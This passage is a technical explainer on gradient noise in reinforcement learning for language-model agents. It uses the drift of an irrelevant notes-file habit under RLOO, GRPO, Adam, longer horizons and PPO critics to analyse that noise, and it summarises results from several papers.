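For a group of any size, the average credit that RLOO gives the file is

(1/G) Σ (y − p)(R − mean of the others) = 1/(G − 1) × Σ (y − ȳ)(R − R̄)

where ȳ is the share of the group's rollouts that contain a file and R̄ is the group's mean return. The right-hand side is the ordinary sample covariance between writing the file and the return. The logit rises when files and successes coincide in the group more often than their frequencies would predict, and falls when they coincide less often. For an irrelevant action the true covariance is zero, so the whole movement is estimation error.

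To find the size of this error, hold the returns fixed and let only the files vary. Each y has variance p(1 − p), and the formula multiplies it by (R − R̄)/(G − 1). The variance of the sum is therefore p(1 − p) times Σ(R − R̄)²/(G − 1)². The sum of squares is (G − 1)Var(R) on average, which gives

Var(credit) = p(1 − p) Var(R) / (G − 1)

If the baseline were the true mean return, the denominator would be G instead of G − 1. Estimating the baseline from the group therefore adds as much noise as losing one rollout would. With p = 0.5, a success rate of one half and eight rollouts, the standard deviation of the credit is 0.094, compared with 0.088 when the baseline is the true mean.

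### Group size and total rollouts

One update normally covers B different prompts with G rollouts each. If the agent has a single habit of writing notes files, whatever the bug, the update averages B independent covariances. The variance is then

p(1 − p) Var(R) / (BG) × G/(G − 1)

The first part depends only on the total number of rollouts, BG. Group size matters only through the factor G/(G − 1), which is 2 for pairs, 1.14 for groups of eight and 1.02 for groups of 64.

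A habit can also belong to one prompt. The agent might open a particular irrelevant file only when it repairs one particular bug. The other prompts in the batch then carry no information about the habit, and the noise depends on G. With 512 rollouts per update and p and the success rate both at one half, the standard deviations are:

| Group size | Prompts | Credit of a habit shared by all prompts | Credit of a habit on one prompt |
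|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 0.0156 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.0118 | 0.094 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.0111 | 0.031 |

The last column describes one visit to the prompt. Larger groups leave room for fewer prompts, so each prompt comes up less often. Over a whole run, eight groups of 8 on the same prompt give nearly as precise an average as one group of 64.

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, derive a formula for the error of the whole RLOO gradient, which provides a check on this result. The expected squared error is

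c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

The constant c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts. The constants c₂ and c₃ measure chance variation among rollouts of the same prompt, and the c₃ term arises because the group has to estimate its own baseline. For the notes file, the true gradient is zero on every prompt, so c₁ is zero. Both c₂ and c₃ equal p(1 − p)Var(R), and their terms add up to p(1 − p)Var(R)/(B(G − 1)), the same as above.

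Gong and colleagues also estimated the constants for real language models on five tasks, using the weights in the last few layers. The ratio c₃/c₂ was between 0.91 and 1.01, close to its value of exactly 1 for an irrelevant action. The constant c₁ was smaller by a factor of about 7 on one synthetic task and about 290 and 510 on two mathematics datasets. At ordinary group sizes, most of the gradient error on those two datasets therefore comes from chance differences between rollouts of the same prompt.

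With a fixed number of rollouts, the formula has its minimum at a group size of 1 + √(c₃/c₁). The estimated minimum is about 4 for the synthetic task, and 18 and 24 for the mathematics datasets. If c₁ is zero, as for the notes file, larger groups are always slightly better. Gong and colleagues found that the best group size changes during training and built a method that re-estimates it. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, presented it as a fixed property of the data and the model.

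An 8-billion-parameter model trained with a fixed group size of 4 averaged 40.8 percent accuracy on ten mathematics benchmarks. With fixed groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64, the averages were 43.7, 44.2, 41.4 and 44.5 percent. The adaptive method reached 45.1 percent. Accuracy did not rise steadily with group size, and the dip at 32 suggests that differences between runs are about as large as the effect of group size.

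*SALT* (2026) reports that the number of independent learning signals levels off as groups grow, because many rollouts push the weights in similar directions. This limits what the model learns from a larger group. But the noise on a single habit still shrinks as groups grow, because the model samples each rollout independently.

### When a real effect overtakes the noise

Suppose now that writing the notes file really does help a little and raises the success rate by δ. The expected credit is p(1 − p)δ per update. As with the two slightly unequal arms earlier, this push eventually overtakes the random movement. With a constant step size, the two are equal after T updates, where

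T = Var(R) / (p(1 − p) δ² B(G − 1))

The learning rate cancels, provided that p changes little in the meantime.

For a gain of one percentage point, with p and the success rate both at one half, one group of 8 per update gives T = 0.25/(0.25 × 0.0001 × 7), or about 1,430 updates. With 64 groups per update, T is about 22. Both take about 11,400 rollouts in total. By then, about 84 percent of training runs have moved in the right direction. Four times as many updates raise this to about 98 percent.

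The number of updates needed depends strongly on the size of the effect and on how often the agent already writes the file. A gain of ten points exceeds the noise after about 14 updates with one group of 8. A gain of one point takes about 4,000 updates if the agent writes the file 10 percent of the time, and about 36,000 if it does so 1 percent of the time.

Large training runs average over many more rollouts. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral, describes tests with batches of 8,192 rollouts. With groups of 8 and p at one half, the effect of a habit that raises success by one percentage point across all prompts would exceed the noise by the second update. For a habit that raises it by a tenth of a point, this would take about 140 updates. In a run of that size, a widespread habit that drifts purely by chance must have little or no effect on success. A habit that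 appears on only a few prompts is averaged over far fewer rollouts.

### Groups that agree

If every rollout in a group succeeds, or every one fails, the returns are all equal, so every advantage is zero and no action gets credit or blame. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. If the success rate is q, a group is silent with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. For eight rollouts, that is less than 1 percent when q is 0.5, but 43 percent when q is 0.9 or 0.1.

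Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems that lists how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They calculated that 59 percent of groups would be silent with four rollouts, 44 percent with eight and 17 percent with 64. The model solved about 11 percent of the problems either every time or never, and groups for those problems would be silent at any size. These figures assume fixed solve rates, so the share of silent groups in a real training run could be different. In a simulation with 6,000 very simple policies, that share rose as the policies mastered their prompts.

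Silent groups, in which all eight rollouts earn the same reward, cause no drift. When the agent always solves a task, every reward equals the group mean, so the logit does not move. The variance formula above already counts silent groups as zeros.

DAPO replaces silent groups with mixed ones. If every prompt has a success rate of 90 percent, this makes both the variance of the update and the average push from a real effect about 1.76 times as large. The real effect then overtakes the noise in fewer updates, but each update takes about 1.76 times as many rollouts, so the total number of rollouts needed stays the same.

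Some training programs avoid silent groups by choosing which prompts to train on. The program in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) favours prompts that the model solves about half the time. The return varies most on those prompts, so the model can learn more from them, but they also add the most noise per rollout to habits that don't affect the outcome.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

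GRPO divides the advantages in a mixed group by their standard deviation, so their squares average 1. If we hold the advantages fixed and let the files vary, the variance of the average credit is p(1 − p)/G however many rollouts succeeded, so a group with one success is as noisy as an evenly split one. Without the division, the variance is p(1 − p)/G times the variance of the group's returns, which is 0.25 for an even split and 7/64, about 0.11, for one success among eight.

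*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when the program divides by the true standard deviation of the return, the minimum noise in a prompt's gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the return. For a prompt with a 1 percent success rate, this would multiply the noise variance by about 100. A real program divides by the group's standard deviation instead. A mixed group of eight has a variance of at least 7/64, so this multiplies the noise variance by at most 64/7, or about 9.

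*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) claims the opposite, that dividing by the standard deviation lowers the variance of the gradient and stabilises training. With returns of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is never more than one half, so the division at least doubles every advantage and, at the same learning rate, increases the noise on a useless habit. It also makes the pushes from different groups more equal in size, which may help stability if the engineers also lower the learning rate.

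The choice of normalisation seems to have little effect on accuracy. The Magistral team compared normalising within each group, normalising across a larger batch, and not normalising, and found no significant difference in test performance or in how response length grew. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps with each of several variants. Dr. GRPO beat the standard method by 0.3 percentage points with one random seed and 1.8 with another, about as much as results differed between seeds. Neither experiment tracked habits that don't affect the outcome, which could differ between equally accurate models.

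### Are group advantages biased?

Researchers disagree about whether group advantages are biased, partly because they average over different sets of groups. Garg and colleagues point out that the group mean falls below the true mean in about half of all groups, which inflates every advantage in those groups. They acknowledge that the estimate is unbiased when averaged over all groups. They are mainly concerned with graded rewards, where a wrong answer can get positive credit because it is less bad than the rest of its group. Their method prevents this by keeping the baseline above a fixed threshold.

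Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, average only over mixed groups, because silent groups do not change the model. For a prompt with a 10 percent success rate, the mean return of the mixed groups of eight is about 17.6 percent, since the excluded groups are nearly all failures. A correct answer then gets an average advantage of about 0.79 instead of the true 0.9. Almost all of this shortfall comes from including a rollout's own return in the mean, which multiplies the average advantage by 7/8. Yang and colleagues state that the average error over all groups is zero. They also propose reweighting prompts by difficulty, which improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. The gain may come from the extra weight on hard prompts, whether or not the original advantages are biased.

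Even with both effects, an irrelevant action gets zero credit on average. If the action doesn't change the distribution of returns, then whether a rollout contains the file is independent of every return in the group. It is also independent of any advantage the program calculates from the returns alone, with or without the silent groups. The average credit is therefore the average advantage times the average of y − p, and the average of y − p is zero.

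*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another bias, in tasks with several steps. GRPO compares the return with the average return from the start of the task, even when the agent is already close to success or failure. The estimated advantage of a later action is therefore off by the difference between that average and the average return from the agent's current state. This difference is fixed before the agent chooses the action, so it adds noise to an irrelevant action's credit but leaves the mean at zero.

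Dividing by the group's standard deviation can bias the gradient when an action changes the spread of the returns but not their mean. *Cord* (2026) leaves out the division because the standard deviation depends on the rollout's own reward, which breaks the proof that the gradient is unbiased. Suppose the usual action always earns a return of 1, and a risky alternative earns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so both average 1. In a group of eight with one risky rollout, the risky rollout's advantage without the division is +7.875 one time in ten and −0.875 nine times in ten, which averages to zero. With the division, the advantages become +2.65 and −2.65, which average −2.1, so GRPO would steadily train the agent away from the risky action. This cannot happen when returns are only 0 or 1, because two actions with the same mean then also have the same spread.

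### Adam and weights that receive only noise

The calculations so far assume that the program adds the credit, times a learning rate, directly to the logit. Most engineers instead train language models with Adam or a close variant. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and a running average of their squares, v, and changes the weight by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

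where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a weight's gradient is pure noise with mean zero. If the batch grows from 8 rollouts to 512 in groups of the same size, the typical gradient becomes 8 times smaller. Adam's m and √v shrink by the same factor, so the step size stays the same. After T updates, the standard deviation of the weight's total movement is roughly the learning rate times √T, whatever the batch size. Jackson (2023), in *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer*, points out this difference from plain gradient descent, whose steps are inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size when the true gradient is zero. Adam's steps start to shrink only when the gradient is so small that ε dominates the denominator.

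For a fixed number of rollouts, larger batches still reduce the drift because there are fewer updates. With 100,000 rollouts, batches of 8 give 12,500 updates and batches of 512 give about 195. At the same learning rate, a noise-only weight drifts about 112 times the learning rate with batches of 8 and 14 times with batches of 512, an 8-fold reduction. With the plain gradient, the reduction would be 64-fold.

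Engineers usually raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which cancels even this reduction. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, recommend scaling Adam's learning rate with the square root of the batch size. In the example, this makes the learning rate 8 times larger, so the weight drifts as far as it did with the small batches. They tested such adjustments on 16 video games and found that final performance changed little as they went from 256 parallel copies of each game down to one. Without the change to Adam's learning rate, training became highly unstable at the smallest batch size.

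Adam has little effect on how easily a useful habit can be told from a useless one. It divides the average gradient and the noise by the same number, so as long as noise dominates the gradient, distinguishing a one-point gain from noise still takes roughly 1,430 updates with one group of 8 and 22 with 64 groups. Adam does change how far a useless habit drifts during those updates.

Adam also weakens a policy's tendency to stay near 0 or 1, because it divides out most of the decrease in step size there. If a single weight controls the logit and Adam's learning rate is 0.01, the logit typically moves by one unit in about 10,000 updates, whether p is 0.5 or 0.01. This no longer holds when p is so small that the agent almost never writes the file in the roughly 1,000 updates that v usually covers. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) notes more generally that v may adapt too slowly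 when the noise changes quickly.

Adam also strengthens the effect of a weak systematic push. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* considers a weight that several tasks share with strength λ. A self-reinforcing error in that weight grows at a rate proportional to λ² with the plain gradient, but proportional to λ with Adam. At λ = 0.1, the error therefore grows 100 times more slowly than at λ = 1 with the plain gradient, but only 10 times more slowly with Adam.

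In a real network, each weight affects many actions, and v includes the noise from all of them. If most of a weight's noise comes from other actions, the notes file causes only a small part of the weight's movement, but the rest of that movement can still change how often the agent writes the file. With plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, a larger batch at the same learning rate does shrink the steps of a weight that receives only noise. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain stochastic gradient descent matched the accuracy of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

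## An early step in a long episode: what grows with length and what does not

The formulas for the notes file so far do not include the episode's length. The agent writes the file as its first action and may take hundreds more before the tests run. With a single reward at the end, the credit for that first action does not get noisier just because more unrelated events come between it and the reward, though length adds noise in several other ways.

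### One reward at the end

The horizon, H, is the number of actions in an episode. Suppose that the agent decides about the notes file in its first action, takes H − 1 further actions, and earns 1 or 0 at the end. The credit for the first action is (R − b)(y − p), and its variance is, as before,

p(1 − p) [Var(R) + (mean return − b)²]

The standard deviation of the first action's credit does not depend on the episode length H. If p and the success rate are both one half and the baseline is perfect, it is 0.25 for an episode of 5 actions and for one of 5,000. The later actions decide whether the tests pass, but the return is 1 or 0 however many there are, so its variance is at most 0.25. The first action's credit is also no noisier than the last action's, since both use the same advantage.

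Length still matters indirectly if longer tasks are harder. Suppose that every action has a 1 percent chance of ruining the task. With 5 actions, the success rate is 95 percent and the variance of the return is about 0.05. With 25 actions, the figures are 78 percent and about 0.17, and with 200 actions they are 13 percent and about 0.12. The noise on the opening step is largest at 69 actions, where the agent succeeds half the time, and falls after that.

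Some training programs divide each rollout's update by its number of actions or tokens. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that, for episodes of fixed length, this scales the mean and the standard deviation of the gradient equally. With this division, the plain gradient and an unchanged learning rate, the opening step of an episode 40 times as long would drift 1/40 as much per update. The policy would also learn a useful opening step 1/40 as fast, so it would be no easier to tell learning from drift.

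### Rewards along the way

Now suppose that the agent works through a queue of H bug reports in one episode and earns a reward after each one. It writes the notes file at the start, and the file affects none of the repairs. Reward-to-go removes the rewards that came before an action, so the last action's credit contains one reward, but the first action's credit contains all H of them. If the rewards are independent, each with variance σ², and the baseline is perfect, the variance of the credit is

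first action: p(1 − p) H σ²

last action: p(1 − p) σ²

With 200 bug reports and independent rewards, the first action's credit has 200 times the variance of the last one's and about 14 times the standard deviation. The variance is higher when rewards rise and fall together. If the test server is either working or broken for the whole session, the 200 rewards act like one reward 200 times as large, and the variance is 40,000 times σ² before multiplying by p(1 − p).

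This makes it harder to detect a real but local benefit. If the notes file helps with only one of the bugs, its average credit stays the same as H grows while the variance grows in proportion to H, so the number of updates needed for the benefit to exceed the noise also grows in proportion to H. If the file helps equally with every bug, its average credit grows in proportion to H, and the number of updates needed falls as 1/H.

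Errors in the rewards also add up over a long episode. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE when each step's reward includes an independent random error with mean zero, for example from a careless annotator. They prove that the average update stays correct and that, for a fixed discount rate, the errors add a variance of at most order H, the episode length, divided by the number of rollouts. They also prove that averaging over more rollouts does not remove an error that depends on the action, such as that of a grader that adds 0.01 for any notes file.

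### Discounting

Many programs give later rewards less weight. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives k steps after an action counts γ^k times its value in that action's credit. The variance of the first action's total reward is then

σ² (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ² (1 − γ^(2H)) / (1 − γ²)

However long the episode gets, this never exceeds σ²/(1 − γ²). The table gives the variance as a multiple of σ²:

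| Horizon | No discount | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 24.4 | 19.8 |
| 200 | 200 | 165 | 49.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 433 | 50.3 |

At γ = 0.99, an episode of a thousand steps is hardly noisier for its first action than one of 200.

Discounting also shrinks real effects that come late. At γ = 0.99, a benefit that arrives 200 steps after the action counts for about 13 percent of its value. If the only reward comes at the end, discounting doesn't help separate useful early actions from useless ones, because it shrinks the noise and any real effect by the same factor.

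Discounting can also make a useless action affect the return. Suppose that writing the notes file delays success by one step. With γ = 0.99, 25 steps and a success rate of one half, the delay lowers the expected discounted return by about 0.004. On average, the update then makes the action less likely in every training run. With γ = 1, the setting that Wei and colleagues used throughout, the delay does not change the return.

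### A task in which a longer horizon adds only noise

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of the horizon by itself. At each step, their agent sees a random handwritten digit, names it, and immediately earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its answer does not affect later digits or rewards, so crediting the answer with later rewards adds only noise.

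The researchers controlled how heavily later rewards counted by changing the discount rate. They set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon length, and varied h from 1 to 256. At h = 1 the discount rate is 0, and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256 it is about 0.992, and later rewards add variance to each answer's credit equal to about 64 times the variance of a single reward.

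Substituting this γ into the sum of discounted variances shows that the later rewards add (h + 1/h − 2)/4 times the variance of one reward. The variance of the gradient is therefore a fixed part, which comes from the task, plus a part that grows almost linearly with h. Increasing the batch size by the same factor as the variance cancels the increase. Hilton and colleagues therefore predicted that the number of digits needed to reach a given accuracy would grow linearly with h from a starting value above zero.

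The researchers measured how many digits the agent had to see before it named 99 percent correctly, using networks of several sizes. For each size, this number was close to a linear function of the horizon. The fit was worse for short horizons and for larger networks, and at the shortest horizons the agent needed fewer digits as the horizon grew. They suspected that badly tuned training settings were the cause.

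Because the line starts above zero, doubling a short horizon increases the data needed only slightly, while doubling a long one nearly doubles it. Hilton and colleagues did not know whether realistic tasks ever have horizons that long. They also acknowledged that most environments break their assumption of independent steps, since an early mistake usually changes what the agent faces later.

### A habit that recurs at every step

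The agent writes the notes file once per episode. Suppose instead that it can add a line to the file after each of its H actions, and that a single logit sets the probability p of doing so every time. The scores then add up to the number of lines written minus the expected number, pH.

With p = 0.5 and 200 actions, the agent writes 100 lines on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the baseline is one half and a rollout with 107 lines succeeds, the logit rises by 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 times the learning rate, though the extra lines had nothing to do with the success. A success with 93 lines lowers it by the same amount.

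Each choice contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, so with a perfect baseline and one reward at the end

Var(credit) = H p(1 − p) Var(R)

The standard deviation grows as the square root of H. In an episode of 200 actions it is about 14 times as large as for a choice that the agent makes once. (The variances add without extra terms because each score has an average of zero given everything that happened before it.)

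Whether a longer episode also makes a *useful* recurring habit easier to detect depends on how the benefit accumulates. If each occurrence raises the success rate by the same small amount, the average push grows in proportion to H, which is faster than the noise grows. If the whole habit raises the success rate by a fixed amount regardless of length, the average push stays the same, and the number of updates it needs to exceed the noise grows in proportion to H.

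With Adam, a weight whose gradient is only this noise would move about the same distance at any horizon, just as it does at any batch size.

### More habits that could get lucky

A longer episode also has room for more useless habits, such as listing the directory before each edit, rerunning a test that already passed, or thanking the user at the end. If each habit has its own logit, adding more habits doesn't make any one of them drift further, but the largest upward drift among them tends to increase.

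Among 10 independent quantities that follow a normal distribution, the largest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Among 1,000 it is about 3.2. In the earlier example with a learning rate of 0.1 and 2,500 updates, the logit had a standard deviation of 0.75 and p started at 0.1. Among 10 such habits, the one that drifted up most would typically reach a probability of about 0.26, and among 1,000 it would reach about 0.56. These figures are probably too low, because the steps get larger as p moves from 0.1 towards 0.5.

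This effect grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of habits. It matters mostly to someone investigating a trained agent's strangest behaviour. A rise of three standard deviations would be good evidence of a hidden reward if the investigator had chosen the habit in advance, but chance alone would produce a rise that large in the habit that stands out most among 1,000. A second training run can help to distinguish a hidden reward from chance.

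### Fewer rollouts for the same compute

Long episodes take more compute to generate. Wei and colleagues estimate that generation took about 80 percent of the GPU time in their GRPO runs with agents that use a computer terminal. A fixed compute budget therefore allows fewer episodes when they are longer.

If episodes become 64 times longer and each takes 64 times as much compute, a budget that covered 512 rollouts per update now covers 8. The noise on one opening step in one rollout stays the same, but averaging over fewer rollouts makes the variance of the average credit 64 times larger and its standard deviation 8 times larger. With groups of eight and both p and the success rate at one half, the standard deviation rises from 0.0118 to 0.094.

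The engineers could instead keep 512 rollouts per update and make 1/64 as many updates. With the plain gradient, a useless habit would drift 1/8 as far over the whole run, but a useful habit would gain only 1/64 as much. Either way, chance drift becomes 8 times as large relative to learning.

### The noise in the whole gradient

So far we have considered the noise in a single logit, but each update changes all of the network's weights at once. The same reasoning gives a limit for the gradient as a whole.

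Let X₁, …, X_H be the scores of the H actions, each now a vector with one number per weight. Without a baseline, one rollout contributes R × (X₁ + … + X_H) to the update. The typical size of this contribution depends partly on the squared length of the sum of the scores, which is made up of the squared length of each score and the dot products of different scores. The dot products average zero. For example, when the agent chooses action 7, the score of action 3 is already fixed and the score of action 7 averages zero, so their dot product averages zero. Only the squared lengths remain. If each averages at most a constant C, the squared length of the sum averages at most C × H.

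When the return lies between 0 and 1, multiplying by it can only make the vector shorter, so

variance of the gradient ≤ C H

When the agent collects rewards of size up to r_max at every step, the return can be as large as H × r_max. Squaring it gives

variance of the gradient ≤ C r_max² H³

One factor of H comes from the number of actions, and two come from squaring the return. Wei and colleagues give both bounds and trace the argument to earlier work on policy gradients.

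The constant C depends on the kind of policy. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, calculate it for a softmax policy whose logits are weighted sums of input features. If the feature vectors have length at most φ and the softmax has temperature τ, C is 4φ²/τ². A lower temperature makes the policy more decisive and raises the limit, but C does not depend on the number of steps.

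The H³ bound describes a bad case, such as a program that uses no baseline when every step gives about the same positive reward. With a perfect baseline and independent rewards that no action affects, the variance of the return is only Hσ², and the variance of the gradient is at most C σ² H². Using reward-to-go roughly halves the gradient variance.

Wei and colleagues write that spreading one reward across more actions raises the noise. This is true of the whole gradient, which sums H noisy contributions instead of a few, but each contribution is as noisy as in a short episode.

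### When every update has the same length

The total matters when the program rescales each update to a fixed length, or nearly so. The true gradient may not grow with H, and then noise takes up more of each step. Wei and colleagues express this with a noise scale, ν, which is the variance of one rollout's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For an unbiased method and a batch of B rollouts, the average cosine of the angle between the update and the true gradient is approximately

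1 / √(1 + ν/B)

A cosine of 1 means that the update points exactly the right way, and 0 means that it points sideways.

They measured ν for GRPO on two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings up a pole and balances it. In HalfCheetah, it makes a two-dimensional animal run by controlling six joints. To know the true gradient well enough, they averaged about two million rollouts for each policy they examined. The last row uses their formula to estimate the cosine for a batch of 64 rollouts:

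| | 5 actions | 25 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scale, Pendulum | 13 | 447 | 533 |
| Noise scale, HalfCheetah | 144 | 1,949 | 4,032 |
| Cosine with 64 rollouts, HalfCheetah | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.125 |

When the cosine is 0.125, an update of length 1 moves the weights 0.125 along the true gradient and about 0.99 at right angles to it. To a first approximation, the movement at right angles does not change the expected return. Useless habits change through this kind of movement, so in long episodes nearly all of a small-batch update can go into behaviour that the reward does not measure.

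The noise scale grew with episode length, but not linearly. Over a 40-fold increase in length, it rose 28-fold in HalfCheetah and about 41-fold in Pendulum, where most of the increase came between 5 and 25 actions. In HalfCheetah, the variance of the plain REINFORCE gradient followed the bound more closely than the noise scale did, rising about 42-fold if we multiply the reported averages. The signal also grew, as the squared norm of the true gradient roughly doubled in HalfCheetah and rose 30-fold in Pendulum.

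Rescaling each update to a fixed length shrinks the drift of any single habit. If the episode has H equally noisy choices, each with its own logit, the update moves each logit by about 1/√H of that length. The policy also learns useful actions more slowly by the same factor. If engineers compensate by making the learning rate √H times as large, each useless habit drifts as far as it would in a short episode, and the long episode has more of them.

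### What a critic can remove

A critic is a second network that learns to predict the return from the current situation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that came before GRPO, normally uses one. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is a formula that can evaluate an action from the critic's predictions before the episode ends.

With one reward at the end and no discounting, GAE is a weighted sum of the changes in the critic's prediction after the action. The change k steps later has weight λ^k, where λ is between 0 and 1. The last change is the actual return minus the critic's final prediction.

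If λ is 1, the changes add up to the return minus the critic's prediction at the moment of the action, so the critic is only a baseline. For an opening step, it helps no more than a good per-prompt baseline would, because the outcome still depends on later luck. It helps later actions more. Wei and colleagues trained two critics on mathematics problems, one of which was given the reference answer and a solution. At the last token of a response, the better-informed critic explained 97 percent of the variance in the return and the other 53 percent. Near the start of the response, the two were nearly identical.

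If λ is 0, the credit for the opening step depends only on how the critic's prediction changes right after it. A perfect critic would predict the same success rate with and without the notes file, so the advantage would always be zero and there would be no drift.

Suppose a real, imperfect critic predicts a success rate 3 percentage points too high whenever the notes file is in the model's context. This error raises the prediction when the agent writes the file and is corrected only at the end of the episode, when the actual result arrives. GAE weights that correction by λ^(H−1), so the opening step's advantage keeps a fraction 1 − λ^(H−1) of the error.

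The noise moves the other way. If the critic is otherwise accurate and news about the outcome arrives evenly over the episode, each change in the prediction has variance Var(R)/H, and the opening step's advantage has variance (1 − λ^(2H)) / (H(1 − λ²)) times Var(R). For λ = 0.95:

| Horizon | Share of the outcome's variance that remains | Share of the critic's error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
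| 25 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

At 200 actions, the outcome adds almost no chance noise to the opening step's credit, but the critic's mistake still counts in full. At 25 actions with p = 0.1, the expected credit from the mistake is 0.09 × 0.03 × 0.71, or about 0.0019 per rollout. That is about the credit the file would get if it actually raised the success rate by two percentage points.

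Whether this push repeats between training runs depends on why the critic is wrong. If a few early successes happened to contain the file, the push will last until more data corrects the critic, and another run's critic may have the opposite error. But the critic may also associate the file with easy tasks because the agent writes it more often on them. That error can recur in every run, and it brings back the confusion between the habit and task difficulty that REINFORCE avoids.

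With a fixed λ, the credit given to early actions depends more on the critic as episodes get longer. Wei and colleagues therefore set λ = 1 − 1/(αH), following an earlier method. For long episodes, the actual return then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the first step's credit, regardless of length. This weight is nearly zero for α = 0.1, about 0.14 for α = 0.5 and about 0.51 for α = 1.5. Under the same assumptions as in the table, the share of the outcome's variance that remains in that credit also doesn't depend on length, and is about 0.05, 0.25 and 0.55 for the same three values of α.

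### PPO and GRPO at three horizons

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, wanted to know when a critic is worth having. They compared PPO with GRPO at the same number of rollouts per update in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The control tasks lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions. They summed the usual per-step rewards, rescaled the total to between 0 and 1, and gave it only at the end, so the H bound applies and the H³ bound does not.

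Each control run made 5,000 updates of fixed length, and each setting had five random seeds. GRPO compared groups of 16 rollouts from the same starting state (4 at the smallest batch) and did not divide by the standard deviation. The researchers counted one method as ahead if its average score was higher by more than two standard errors. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead of PPO, or from which PPO no longer led and the two finished level:

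| Task | Actions | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | 256 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | 65,536 | level from 65,536 | level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,096 | level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

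The largest batches were 4,096 rollouts for 5 actions, 16,384 for 25 and 65,536 for 200. In Pendulum with the heaviest use of the critic, the batch GRPO needed rose from 4 to 65,536 as the episode became 40 times longer. If variance grew in proportion to H and nothing else changed, we would expect only a 40-fold increase.

In the later pendulum study, a longer episode was also a different and harder problem, whereas the handwritten-digit experiment kept the task the same as the horizon grew. An agent that controls a pendulum for 5 steps has little to learn, and GRPO scored about as well with 4 rollouts per update as with 4,096. The pendulum study therefore supports the earlier finding that longer horizons need more data, but it doesn't confirm that the relationship is linear.

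HalfCheetah with 200 actions is an exception to the pattern. GRPO matched the PPO variant that relied most on its critic at only 256 rollouts, fewer than it needed with 25 actions. This is probably because the critic is biased. In HalfCheetah, that variant's average gradient moved further from the true direction as training went on, and a larger batch cannot correct that error. PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of the α = 1.5 variant at every batch size in the control tasks, so a baseline that updates during the episode was apparently enough for most of the benefit.

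### Language models and terminal agents

In the first of the two language-model settings, a 3-billion-parameter model answered mathematics problems in one response of up to 4,096 tokens, with three seeds per configuration. GRPO outperformed the α = 0.1 variant at 1,024 or more rollouts per update. It caught up with the α = 0.5 variant at 1,024 rollouts and with the α = 1.5 variant at 256.

In the second, a 4-billion-parameter model ran commands in a terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests on the final state of the computer set the reward. This is close to the bug-fixing agent. The rollouts could come from a policy up to four versions old, which adds an error of its own. After 200 updates, the average scores on two sets of terminal tasks, in percent, were:

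| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The model scored 18.0 before training. PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batches, and the three methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048 rollouts. PPO's critic saved compute only when there were few rollouts. PPO with 128 rollouts roughly matched GRPO with 512 and used about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342, but at 2,048 rollouts GRPO matched PPO while using 18 to 29 percent less compute.

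GRPO needed at least as large a batch to match the same PPO variants on terminal tasks as on math tasks, but the two settings differ in their models, tasks and training procedures as well as in episode length. Wei and colleagues say the comparison does not isolate the effect of episode length.

The terminal experiment also had only one training run for each combination of method and batch size. The standard errors, between 0.5 and 0.9 points, come from testing each trained model eight times, so they do not include variation between training runs with different seeds. At 128 rollouts the α = 0.5 variant scored 1.8 points higher than the α = 1.5 variant, and at 512 it scored 1.3 points lower. On a separate set of validation tasks, the order was reversed at both batch sizes. Such reversals could easily come from chance differences between training runs, which only repeated runs could measure.

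## When the sampling model and the trained model differ: the zero disappears

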